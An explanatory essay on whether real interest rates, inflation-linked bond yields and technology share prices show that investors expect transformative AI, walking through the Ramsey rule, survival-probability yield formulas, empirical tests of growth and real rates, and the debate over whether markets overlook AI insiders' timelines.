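# Do financial markets anticipate transformative AI? What interest rates and technology shares reveal about AI timelines

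## How bond yields and share prices carry expectations about the future

A government bond promises fixed payments on fixed dates, and a share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. How much investors will pay for either depends on what they think the world will be like when the money arrives, years or decades from now, so economists can infer those beliefs from prices. Some well-informed people now expect artificial intelligence to transform the world within years. If enough investors agreed, should bond and share prices reflect that expectation?

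*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines transformative AI as technology that changes the human trajectory at least as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. It models two cases. "Aligned" AI, which pursues goals that match human values, raises the growth of world output above 30% a year, enough to double output in under three years. "Unaligned" AI causes human extinction. Having short timelines means believing that transformative AI will probably arrive within about ten years.

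A person can expect a great deal from AI without expecting 30% growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030, and in the modest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by the end of that period. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses a less demanding definition of transformative AI, which includes any AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, through consumption or through the risk of extinction. Evidence that investors expect transformative AI in this sense is not by itself evidence that they expect 30% growth.

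People are still discussing this question after several generations of AI models. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded at the end of March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

### What a bond's yield measures

The simplest bond makes a single payment. It is called a zero-coupon bond because it lacks the regular interest payments, or coupons, that most other bonds make. Suppose one pays $1,000 in thirty years and sells today for $552. The buyer's money grows at 2% a year, since $552 compounded at that rate for thirty years comes to $1,000. That growth rate is the bond's yield. In general, a zero-coupon bond that costs V today and pays 1 after h years has a yield of V^(−1/h) − 1.

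The $1,000 payment is fixed, so a higher yield means a lower price. If investors start to require 3% a year for lending over thirty years, they will pay only $412 for the same bond, and anyone who bought it at $552 has lost about a quarter of the investment on paper. At 5%, the price is $231.

The prices of shorter bonds move much less when interest rates change. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin*, an investor pays $1,000 for a ten-year bond with a 3% coupon. A year later, the bond is worth $925 if market rates have risen to 4%, because new bonds pay more, and $1,082 if rates have fallen to 2%. The one-point rise lowers this bond's price by 7.5%, while the same rise lowers the price of the thirty-year zero-coupon bond by a quarter. People who want to bet on a change in long-run expectations therefore tend to look at the longest bonds.

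Bonds of different maturities also help show when investors expect a change. Suppose that ten-year zero-coupon bonds yield 2% and thirty-year ones yield 3%. Together, these yields imply a return, called a forward yield, of about 3.5% a year over the last twenty of the thirty years. If investors expected AI to change the economy in the 2040s but not before, the change should appear in forward yields for the 2040s and hardly at all in the yield on a two-year bond.

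### Real yields, inflation and the term premium

An ordinary Treasury bond pays a fixed number of dollars, and nobody knows what a dollar will buy in thirty years. Its yield, called the nominal yield, therefore reflects expected inflation as well as the real yield, which is the return after inflation. Theories about AI and interest rates concern the real yield, because the prospect of extra growth or extinction changes how much people value future goods today.

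The US government also sells bonds whose real yield anyone can look up, which removes most of the guesswork about inflation. As the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* explains, the principal of these bonds rises with consumer prices and falls with deflation, and the Treasury pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal. If consumer prices rise by half over the life of the bond, $1,000 of principal becomes $1,500 and the interest payments grow in proportion. At maturity, the holder never gets back less than the original principal. TIPS have terms of five, ten or thirty years. Their real yield can be negative, because the auction rules let investors bid so high that they accept a loss after inflation.

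The gap between the yields of an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS of the same maturity is called breakeven inflation. If the first yields 4% and the second 1.5%, inflation of 2.5% a year would make the two equally good investments. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *10-Year Breakeven Inflation Rate* treats this gap as the inflation that market participants expect, on average, over the next ten years. The gap is a slightly imperfect measure of that expectation, because investors may pay extra for protection against inflation, which widens it, and may want a higher yield on TIPS because these are harder to trade, which narrows it. In the January 2023 blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledge that risk premia and trading frictions make inflation-linked yields an imperfect measure of real rates. They use the raw yields anyway because they consider the usual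 alternative, subtracting a statistical estimate of expected inflation from a nominal yield, to be worse. This seems the right choice for a question about AI.

Long-term yields also include a term premium, the extra compensation investors usually want for locking in one rate when short rates may turn out differently than expected. Someone who wants to lend for thirty years can buy a thirty-year bond or a series of short ones, each bought when the last matures. If investors did not mind risk, the thirty-year yield would roughly equal the average of the short yields they expected over that period. Adrian, Crump and colleagues (2014), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, split Treasury yields into expected short-term yields and the term premium.

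The split between expected short rates and the term premium matters whenever someone attributes a move in long yields to AI. Expectations of faster growth should affect yields mainly through the expected path of short rates, whereas worry about government borrowing can raise the term premium without any change in views about growth. Liberty Street Economics (2017), the New York Fed's blog, reports that the Financial Times' Alphaville column looked for the largest one-day increases in the premium since 2000. It found an odd mix of days, including the day after the 2016 US election, and most had to do with fiscal matters. The premium can't be observed directly, so economists estimate it from statistical models, investor surveys or both, and the estimates depend on the method.

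### Why shares are harder to read than bonds

A share has no fixed payment, so its price is the value today of the profits that investors expect the company to pay out, discounted for the wait and the risk. In the simplest case, a share pays the same amount D every year forever, investors discount at a rate r, and the price is P = D/r. At a discount rate of 5%, a share that pays $5 a year is worth $100.

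Now suppose that investors come to expect transformative AI. They double their forecast of the company's profits to $10 a year, and because they expect everyone to be much richer later, they also raise their discount rate to 10%. The share price stays at $100. At a discount rate of 15%, it would have fallen to $67. A share price depends on both expected profits and the discount rate, and the price alone doesn't show how much each has changed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make this point in an appendix to the 2023 post, where they call the attempt to extract AI expectations from share prices futile. That goes too far, since a chipmaker's share price relative to the rest of the stock market may still hold some information. A safe bond is easier to interpret because its payment is known, which leaves only the discount rate to work out.

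Economists have a more general way to write this, which covers bonds and shares at once:

price = E[M × payoff]

E is the expected value, an average over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future. It is called "stochastic" because it varies from one future to another. M is low in futures where people are rich, because an extra $1,000 matters little to them, and high in futures where they are poorer and it matters more. Andrews and Farboodi note that such an M exists as long as nobody can make a riskless profit without investing anything, even if some risks cannot be insured.

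Suppose M is 0.5 for an ordinary future thirty years from now, 0.05 for a future in which aligned AI has made everyone very rich, and 0 for extinction, because no one would be left to use the money. An inflation-protected bond pays $1,000 in thirty years unless humanity is extinct. A share makes a single payment on the same date, $1,000 in the ordinary future and $10,000 in the AI boom.

| What investors believe | Bond price | Bond yield | Share price |
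|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary future for certain | $500 | 2.3% | $500 |
| Even chance of ordinary future or AI boom | $275 | 4.4% | $500 |
| Even chance of ordinary future or extinction | $250 | 4.7% | $250 |

In the boom case, the share pays ten times as much, but each dollar is worth a tenth as much to investors, so the share's price does not change. The bond's price falls by almost half. This is why Andrews and Farboodi study government bonds to learn what investors think about AI, even though the bonds have no direct connection to it. The zero-coupon yield depends only on the average of M.

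But the average of M can change for several reasons. The yield is high in both AI rows of the table, so one cannot tell from the yield alone whether investors expect a boom or extinction. The Ramsey rule, a formula that ties the real interest rate to impatience, expected growth and the risk of death, leads to the same ambiguity. Andrews and Farboodi partly resolve it by comparing the prices of two assets that pay on the same date. Extinction makes both worthless, so a greater chance of it lowers both prices in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. In the table, the bond's price is equal to the share's in the extinction row but only 55% of it in the boom row.

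M can also rise. If investors saw a 50% chance that AI would leave them poorer, and M in that future were 0.8, the bond's price would rise to $650 and its yield would fall to 1.4%. Low yields therefore do not by themselves prove that investors have ignored AI. That conclusion also requires an argument that AI would either make the typical bondholder richer or kill them.

### What it means for a market to expect something

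The phrase "markets expect transformative AI" means that prices are roughly where they would be if traders believed it was coming. The debate over whether anyone should learn from those prices draws on the efficient market hypothesis. In the form that Chow and colleagues use, it holds that a security's price already incorporates the public information about it, so nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading on that information. This is because someone who notices that a price is too low will buy the security until it no longer is.

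The hypothesis does not require prices to be correct. Chow and colleagues write that the current price is almost certainly wrong, and claim only that nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower. They also acknowledge the joint hypothesis problem, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in 1970. Showing that a price is wrong requires a model of the right price, so any test of the market is also a test of that model. If real yields look too low for a world on the verge of transformative AI, either investors have misjudged AI or the model is wrong about how AI affects yields.

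Calling markets efficient can involve two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that prices reflect investors' beliefs. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices, crudely, as a wealth-weighted average across investors. A thousand AI researchers with short timelines and ordinary savings would therefore hardly move the Treasury market, where private investors held about $17 trillion of debt at the start of 2023. Prices can also fail to reflect the beliefs of wealthy investors if trading on those beliefs is too costly or too risky, obstacles that economists call limits to arbitrage.

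The other claim is that the beliefs are right, or at least better than anyone else's. Chow and colleagues recall that in 1954 the economist Armen Alchian, then at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, noticed that lithium producers' shares had risen by 461% after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests, while shares in producers of other candidate metals had stayed flat. He correctly inferred that the bombs contained lithium, and RAND's leadership suppressed his paper. The case shows that prices can collect scattered knowledge, but some people already knew what was in the bomb. Since nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, a market that is good at gathering facts may be no better than other forecasters at judging something so unprecedented.

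It is also possible that most traders have never thought about AI timelines. Readers of the 2023 post *AGI and the EMH* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what that would imply. One commenter argued that denying traders had thought about timelines meant rejecting the efficient market hypothesis. Another replied that traders may ignore the subject because they can't profit from it, which would be compatible with the hypothesis. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that prices are less useful as a forecast, because a price that nobody has reason to correct contains little information about AI.

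Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within decades, and that this gave everyone else a reason to doubt short timelines. Others agree that prices showed no such expectation but attribute this to investors overlooking what AI insiders believe. Still others think that people who believe in short timelines have no worthwhile trade to make, so their beliefs could fail to affect prices even if correct. Andrews and Farboodi find that bond yields already change around the time major AI models are released, and conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

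## The case that low real interest rates meant markets did not expect transformative AI

At the end of 2022, thirty-year US government bonds offered a real yield of 1.6%. In a blog post the following month, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that this was far too low if investors expected transformative AI. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be rich in ten years, and no reason if they expect humanity to be extinct by then. If many investors expected either, few would want to lend for thirty years, and the government would have to offer a much higher return.

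The argument holds whether AI turns out well or badly. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin described debating friends in San Francisco who say AI will soon either make everyone rich or kill everyone, and either outcome should raise real interest rates. The argument also holds whether growth speeds up before or only after the most advanced AI arrives, as long as people are much richer by the time the bond matures.

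The three economists turned the post into a paper in November 2023, leaving out the investment advice and adding new evidence. The latest version, from June 2026, is retitled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* and keeps the same core argument. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, describe that argument as the claim that rapid growth and existential risk would each raise long-term real rates through consumption smoothing, people's wish to spread their spending over time.

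### How the Ramsey rule follows from a decision to save

A person with a dollar can spend it today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. Whether lending is worthwhile depends on how much an extra dollar matters to them now and how much it will matter in a year.

Economists usually take the value of one more dollar to someone who consumes C to be C^(−γ), where γ (gamma) measures how quickly that value falls as consumption rises. Someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much value from another dollar when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

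Spending the dollar today is therefore worth C₀^(−γ), where C₀ is consumption today. If the person lends it instead, with interest compounded continuously, they receive e^r dollars in a year, each worth C₁^(−γ), where C₁ is consumption at that point. But people are impatient and discount the future at some rate ρ (rho), and they face an annual risk δ (delta) of dying before they can spend the money, so the loan is worth e^(−ρ−δ) × e^r × C₁^(−γ) today.

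If the loan is worth more than spending the dollar, the person should lend more. If it is worth less, they should lend less, or borrow. They stop adjusting when the two are equal:

C₀^(−γ) = e^(r−ρ−δ) × C₁^(−γ)

If consumption grows at a rate g, then C₁ = C₀ × e^g. Substituting this and dividing both sides by C₀^(−γ) gives

1 = e^(r−ρ−δ−γg)

The right-hand side equals 1 only if the exponent is zero, so

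r = ρ + γg + δ

This is the Ramsey rule with a risk of death added. The real interest rate equals impatience, plus γ times consumption growth, plus the annual risk of death. Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in ρ, but a separate term makes the effect of extinction easier to see.

A single saver takes the interest rate as given and decides how much to save, but when everyone wants to change their saving at once, the interest rate has to adjust. If the whole world learns that it will be rich in 2040, everyone will want to borrow against that wealth, but nobody today can eat food that farmers will grow in 2040. The interest rate has to rise until people are content to consume only what exists now. Chow and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the path of consumption does not change, so only the interest rate adjusts.

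In their example, impatience is 1% a year and γ is 1. Ordinary growth of 2% then implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Real rates in their historical data never exceeded 5%. The value of γ is uncertain, and the usual estimates they cite correspond to values from 0.5 to 5. But even at 0.5, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of 16%.

They also give an example involving extinction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that your income will otherwise stay the same. If the real interest rate is 0%, you can borrow $10 today and repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to collect the debt. Borrowing remains a good deal until the interest rate reaches 100%, when you would owe $20 if you survived, or $10 on average.

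The rule assumes that people know how fast consumption will grow. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which would lower interest rates.

### How much a chance of transformative AI adds to yields

Hardly anyone is certain that transformative AI will arrive by a given date, so the argument needs a way to turn a probability into a yield. Suppose that with probability p, money will be worthless to its holder by year T. Everyone could be dead or, as Andrews and Farboodi also consider, so rich that another dollar makes no difference.

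A zero-coupon bond that matures in year T is then worth only 1 − p of what it would otherwise be worth. If its yield would have been y, its price falls from e^(−yT) to (1 − p) × e^(−yT). The new yield is

y − ln(1 − p)/T

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the second term adds to the yield.

| Probability that money is worthless by the time the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
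|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

The same probability adds three times as much to the ten-year yield as to the thirty-year yield, because the lender has a third as many years to earn compensation for the risk. Ten-year bonds are therefore a better test of very short timelines. If investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years and no chance after that, the ten-year real yield would be 6.9 percentage points higher and the thirty-year yield 2.3.

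The effect also increases steeply at high probabilities. Raising the probability from zero to 20% adds 0.7 percentage points to the thirty-year yield, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 4.6. Long yields are therefore a much better indicator of whether investors are nearly certain that transformative AI is coming than of whether they consider it a serious possibility.

In the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues use a fuller model, in which the economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The 15% was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Chow and colleagues base the arrival date on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared trends in computing power with the amount of computation the human brain performs.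 Her 2022 update put the median arrival date at 2040. They then lengthen or shorten these timelines.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate in the model |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's timelines) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The simple formula gives almost the same results as the model. In the 2032 case, the annual probability of AI arriving stays the same after 2032, so the chance that it has not arrived halves every ten years and is 12.5% after thirty years. The formula adds 6.9 percentage points to the yield, and the model adds 6.5. The model's figure is a little lower because a boom that starts shortly before the bond matures does not have time to make money worthless.

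This also explains why whether AI is aligned hardly affects real rates in the model. With Cotra's timelines, the thirty-year real rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be aligned and 6.3% if it is certain to cause extinction. After ten years of 30% growth, people would consume almost fourteen times as much as before, and with γ at 1, an extra dollar would be worth about 7% as much to them. A bond payment would therefore be worth almost as little to its holder as it would after extinction. With γ at 0.5, the dollar would keep 27% of its value, and alignment would affect rates more.

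### How low yields were in 2023

In the model, the thirty-year real rate is 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's timelines. The actual yield was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their model overstates real rates even without AI, a familiar problem with models this simple, and they put more weight on the three-point difference between the two scenarios. When the model includes a 20% chance that economic growth stops altogether by 2053, Cotra's timelines still add 2.1 points.

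Yields on other bonds were also low. The ten-year US real yield was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, after being below −1% in March of that year. In autumn 2021, the UK sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. A hundred-year Austrian bond yielded less than 3%, even though it offered no protection against inflation and so should have paid more.

Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting timelines of under ten years and also did not expect timelines as short as Cotra's. The first conclusion is much safer than the second. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points to the yield, which was actually 1.6%. If investors had believed in that chance, the yield without AI would have been about −5%, far below anything in the US data.

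Longer timelines are harder to rule out because nobody knows what yields would have been without AI. The thirty-year real yield rose two points during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI, and they were probably right. But if we attribute the whole rise to AI, the formula implies that investors saw a 45% chance of money becoming worthless within thirty years. A 20% chance by 2043 would have added only about one point in the model, and a change of that size is easy to miss when yields move twice as much in a year for other reasons.

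The British bond shows how far yields can be from what the Ramsey rule predicts. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, a real yield of −2.4% would mean that investors expected consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year for fifty years. That is hard to believe, so something else must have been holding the yield down. It could also have offset any rise in the yield from investors expecting a moderate chance of transformative AI.

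Christensen and Rudebusch list several such influences, including ageing populations and heavy precautionary saving in emerging economies. These helped lower the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. Estimates of this rate based on surveys of professional forecasters fell by just over two percentage points between 2007 and the pandemic. Chow and colleagues reply that a jump to 30% growth would outweigh such influences. This is true if investors are confident the jump is coming, but less so if they give it a one-in-five chance.

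### Why the result survives in other models

The Ramsey rule above treats the economy as one household that lives until extinction and faces no individual risks. Real people lose their jobs, cannot always borrow, and die at different times. The November 2023 draft examines whether the result still holds in models that include these complications.

In incomplete-markets models, people cannot insure themselves against every loss of income, so they save to protect themselves. Chow and colleagues take their benchmark from the economist Iván Werning, in whose version these extra savings lower the real rate by a fixed amount:

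r = ρ + γg − a constant

The real interest rate is lower at any given rate of growth, but an extra point of growth still raises it by γ points. This result holds only if people's private risks do not change with the state of the economy. If they do, the formula is more complicated, but higher future consumption still raises the rate, all else equal.

In overlapping-generations models, the young save and the old spend their savings. In a simple version with γ equal to 1, the real rate is ρ + g plus a constant that depends on population growth and capital's share of income. Growth raises the rate here because one generation's savings have to equip a more productive generation of workers. Capital is then scarcer relative to those workers' productivity, so it earns a higher return.

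These models all assume that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. Without that assumption, the prospect of rapid growth would give nobody a reason to save less. Chow and colleagues describe two ways the assumption could fail. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that makes everybody richer leaves them wanting another dollar as much as before. AI might also create new goods that people want badly. Someone with more food and housing than they could use might still value money highly if it could buy a treatment that doubled their lifespan. Neither possibility affects the extinction half of the argument, because people could not spend their savings after extinction.

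The new-goods objection is the more serious of the two, since transformative AI would presumably invent many new goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, summarises the paper and objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025) also has a chapter on the objection. According to Andrews and Farboodi, an appendix to the June 2026 version of the paper covers new goods, comparisons with other people's consumption, and consumers who fail to look ahead. The 2023 draft discussed all three in its main text.

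Inequality could also weaken the effect, because if only a small elite expects to become rich, everyone else may go on saving as usual. In the post, Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, and that economy-wide growth of 30% would be impossible without widespread benefits. The second reply is less convincing, because an economy can produce far more without most households being able to buy much more.

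### Evidence that growth raises real interest rates

Even if the models are sound, bond yields might have little to do with growth in practice. To check this, Chow and colleagues first compared the real yields on inflation-linked bonds at the end of each year with GDP growth over the following ten, fifteen or twenty years. Their data begin in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the US. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They projected this relationship forward from the end of 2022 and got growth over the next decade of 2.6% a year for the US and 0.7% for the UK. They warned that this projection took a crude regression far too seriously.

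The charts contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. The periods 2000 to 2010 and 2001 to 2011 share nine of their ten years, and the US data up to 2022 cover barely two separate decades. The four economies also tend to speed up and slow down together. Aging could also explain the pattern. As a population ages, its workforce grows more slowly and people save more for retirement, so growth and interest rates could fall together without one causing the other.

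The November 2023 draft has a more careful test, which uses growth forecasts instead of the growth that later occurred. Chow and colleagues have data for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, a firm that regularly asks professional forecasters what they expect over the next ten years. They measure real interest rates in two ways. For 14 countries, they use yields on inflation-linked bonds. For the larger sample, they subtract the inflation that forecasters expect from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds. In both cases, they also subtract an estimate of the risk of government default, based on the price of insuring against it.

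They then estimate how much the ten-year real rate rises when expected annual growth is one percentage point higher, using both the levels of the two variables and their changes over different periods.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP growth | Survey-based real rates: consumption growth | Survey-based real rates: GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
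| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change from one survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels, because errors in measuring default risk distort the levels. The coefficients for changes average 0.53. If we read this as an estimate of γ, it is about half the value they assume in their model, so a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would add around 15 points to real rates instead of 28. Even the lowest coefficient, 0.19, would imply an increase of more than five points.

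These projections go far beyond the data, however. Forecasters rarely change their ten-year outlook by much, and Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to remove outliers. Nobody has observed what happens to interest rates when expected growth rises by 28 points. In the regressions, changes in expected growth also explain between 1% and 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, so other influences dominate in normal times.

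A correlation between forecasts and interest rates does not prove that one causes the other. To test for causation, Chow and colleagues planned to use Leonid Kogan and colleagues' measure of new patents, which values each patent by how its owner's share price reacts when the patent is granted. A burst of valuable patents should raise expected growth without being a response to interest rates, so a later rise in real rates would be better evidence of causation. The draft's introduction presents this result as confirmed, but its section on patents contains no estimates, only the words "In progress".

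### Why earlier studies found a weaker link

Andrews and Farboodi cite five earlier studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that find a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. They report that the 2026 version of the paper, however, finds that medium-term real rates are positively correlated across countries with both expected and actual growth. They attribute the difference to the earlier studies' use of shorter-term interest rates, different measures of expected inflation, or both.

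Short-term rates could give misleading results because they also reflect monetary policy. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, prices and wages take time to adjust, so the real rate rises and spending falls. High real rates then coincide with low growth, the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts. Over ten years or more, prices have time to adjust, so the effect of expected growth on interest rates should become visible.

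Many studies also estimate expected inflation from past inflation, which works badly when inflation is changing quickly. Chow and colleagues point out that in September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected only 2.7% for the year ahead. Using past inflation instead of the forecast would make the real interest rate look one percentage point lower than it was. In older data, default risk also distorts estimates of real rates. One long historical series shows real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared that governments would not repay them.

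These are reasonable criticisms, but the larger of the two samples in the 2023 draft has some of the same weaknesses. It covers many emerging economies, where inflation and default are harder to predict, and its coefficients for levels are less than a third as large as those for inflation-linked bonds. Expected growth explains only about 1% of the variation in levels in that sample. Growth and real rates thus appear to be linked, but only loosely. Bond yields are a poor guide to whether investors expect growth of 2% or 3%, but an expectation of 30% growth should still be easy to detect.

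### Evidence that people save less when they expect to die

The extinction half of the argument is harder to test because no one has reliable data on how the risk of human extinction has changed over time. Chow and colleagues instead use studies of individuals whose life expectancy changed, or who learned something new about it.

Two of these studies took place in Malawi. In one, a new AIDS therapy became available in some areas before others, and people whose life expectancy rose saved more and spent more on education. In the other, an experiment, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and the participants then invested more in crops and livestock. In a US study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.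 In a US survey, people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after researchers accounted for differences in income, education and attitudes to risk.

Evidence about whole populations is scarcer. In Sri Lanka, far fewer mothers died in childbirth after 1946, and each additional year of life expectancy led to about 3% more schooling. This fits the theory because education is a kind of investment, but schooling is not the same as lending money, and none of these studies measures an effect on interest rates.

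Several researchers also studied whether fear of nuclear war affected saving during the Cold War. Nuclear war should be a closer parallel to extinction, but Chow and colleagues describe the findings inconsistently. In their January 2023 post, they say that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. In their November draft, they say that a survey of 431 Americans in 1990 and data on US saving over time showed the opposite, while a comparison of 19 countries showed less saving where fear of war was greater. The parallel is also imperfect because many people could survive a nuclear war and would badly need their savings. Expecting a disaster that leaves survivors can therefore lower interest rates, while expecting extinction should raise them.

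The studies of individuals support the basic mechanism, which is easy to accept even without them. But we still don't know how strongly a whole bond market would react to a risk that most investors have never had to think about.

### Long timelines or an inefficient market

Chow and colleagues offered two interpretations of the low yields of early 2023. Markets could be right that transformative AI was unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years, in which case people with shorter timelines should reconsider. Or markets could be badly underestimating AI, in which case anyone who recognized this could profit by betting on higher rates, and philanthropists could borrow cheaply to fund urgent work.

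They favoured the first interpretation because they thought professional investors were unlikely to overlook such a large opportunity. They described yields as the best available "outside view" of AI timelines, meaning a forecast that requires no special knowledge of the technology. An "inside view", such as Cotra's, is a forecast of when AI will reach a certain level, based on the details of the technology. But they answered "Probably!" when they asked whether low yields should change anyone's mind about short timelines, and they called their argument only one of several models that people should consider.

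Halperin still held this view in the Mercatus Center interview of 31 March 2026, although yields had risen considerably. He put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He attributed the increase since the pandemic mostly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He thought investors did not expect anything like 30% growth, even as people in San Francisco were betting tens of billions of dollars and their careers that a new industrial revolution was close.

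He argued that growth of 10% or more would raise interest rates unmistakably, but that the effect of 5% growth would be hard to detect, even though such growth would exceed what the US achieved in the late 1990s. He also thought AI was probably already raising interest rates in a more ordinary way, because technology companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. Meta alone had recently sold bonds worth about $27 billion.

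Halperin himself thinks it quite possible that growth will accelerate rapidly in the long run, perhaps in twenty years. A thirty-year bond bought in 2026 would still have ten years left then, so investors who agreed with him should already want a somewhat higher yield. If they saw a 20% chance that AI would make money worthless before the bond matured, they would want about 0.7 percentage points more, and a yield of 2.75% could easily include that.

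## The case that markets overlook what AI insiders believe

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took low yields as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. In the top comment on the LessWrong copy of their post, a commenter objected that investors had no opinion on the subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote about the debate later that month in *On AI and interest rates* (2023), credits the comment to "Jim".

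Jim argued that the stock market is good at predicting which companies will succeed because many people study companies for a living, and those who do it well attract more money to trade with, so their research has a large effect on prices. He thought nobody was doing the same work on AI timelines. He expected that trading firms' internal messages would contain no discussion of how timelines affect interest rates, and that any trader who had thought about the question would control too little money to move prices. Prices would then contain no information about when transformative AI will arrive.

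An interest-rate trader at a large hedge fund confirmed part of this in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, writing that nobody in that market was talking about AI causing a massive increase in growth. Mowshowitz found Jim's version slightly too strong, because he and some other traders had looked for investments that would benefit if AI pushed up interest rates, but he thought such traders had very little effect on prices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could cause extinction, objected separately that even someone who knew the world was ending would struggle to profit from it.

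Trevor Chow, posting as tmychow, replied that Jim's argument would apply to any mispriced asset. Anyone who finds one believes they have noticed something others missed, and they can profit only if others eventually agree. If that were a reason not to trade, nobody would ever correct a wrong price. Critics therefore need to explain why AI timelines differ from everything else traders disagree about, especially since government bond markets are among the largest and most liquid in the world.

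Part of the explanation could be that investors who believe in short timelines own too little to shift the wealth-weighted average forecast. Suppose investors with 1% of all wealth see a 50% chance that AI will make money worthless within thirty years, and everyone else sees no chance. The average probability is then 0.5%, which adds less than 2 basis points (0.02 percentage points) to the thirty-year yield. If the believers held 10% of all wealth, they would add 17 basis points. Ordinary movements in yields would hide either effect.

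An average like this may understate the influence of better-informed people who bet heavily. *Two Concepts of Markets*, an online essay, describes a working paper on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. The paper found that contracts priced near 70% paid out about 70% of the time, and that this accuracy seemed to come from skilled traders with fewer than 3% of the accounts. The researchers identified these traders by splitting each trader's record in two and checking whether early success predicted later success. So a small minority can be enough to make prices accurate. But most of the money on these platforms is bet on sports, cryptocurrency and politics, where bets pay out soon, so good forecasters get richer and bad ones drop out. Nobody has a record of successful bets on when transformative AI will arrive.

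### Why insiders may not move prices

Employees of AI companies can use a new model and see its test results for weeks or months before its release. Market prices can fail to reflect those results without contradicting the efficient market hypothesis, which covers only public information. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields change around the time of model releases, which may be when investors learn something that employees already knew.

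Insiders' early access to new models can explain why markets lag them by months, but not why thirty-year yields in early 2023 were so far below what short timelines implied. An employee who sees the next model early might change their forecast by only a year or two. Most of the disagreement between insiders and investors must therefore come from how they interpret facts both can see, such as how quickly AI has improved so far.

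Insiders may also have little money to bet with. Employees of private AI companies often hold much of their wealth in shares they can't freely sell, and lenders may be reluctant to accept those shares as collateral. The shares are already a bet on AI, so someone who expects rapid progress has little need for a second bet on interest rates. Mowshowitz similarly argues that outside investors who accept the case for short timelines have better trades available.

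Money invested in AI companies can still affect yields if investors sell bonds or borrow to raise it, but the sums would have to be very large. Even $100 billion is only about 0.6% of the Treasury debt that private investors held at the start of 2023.

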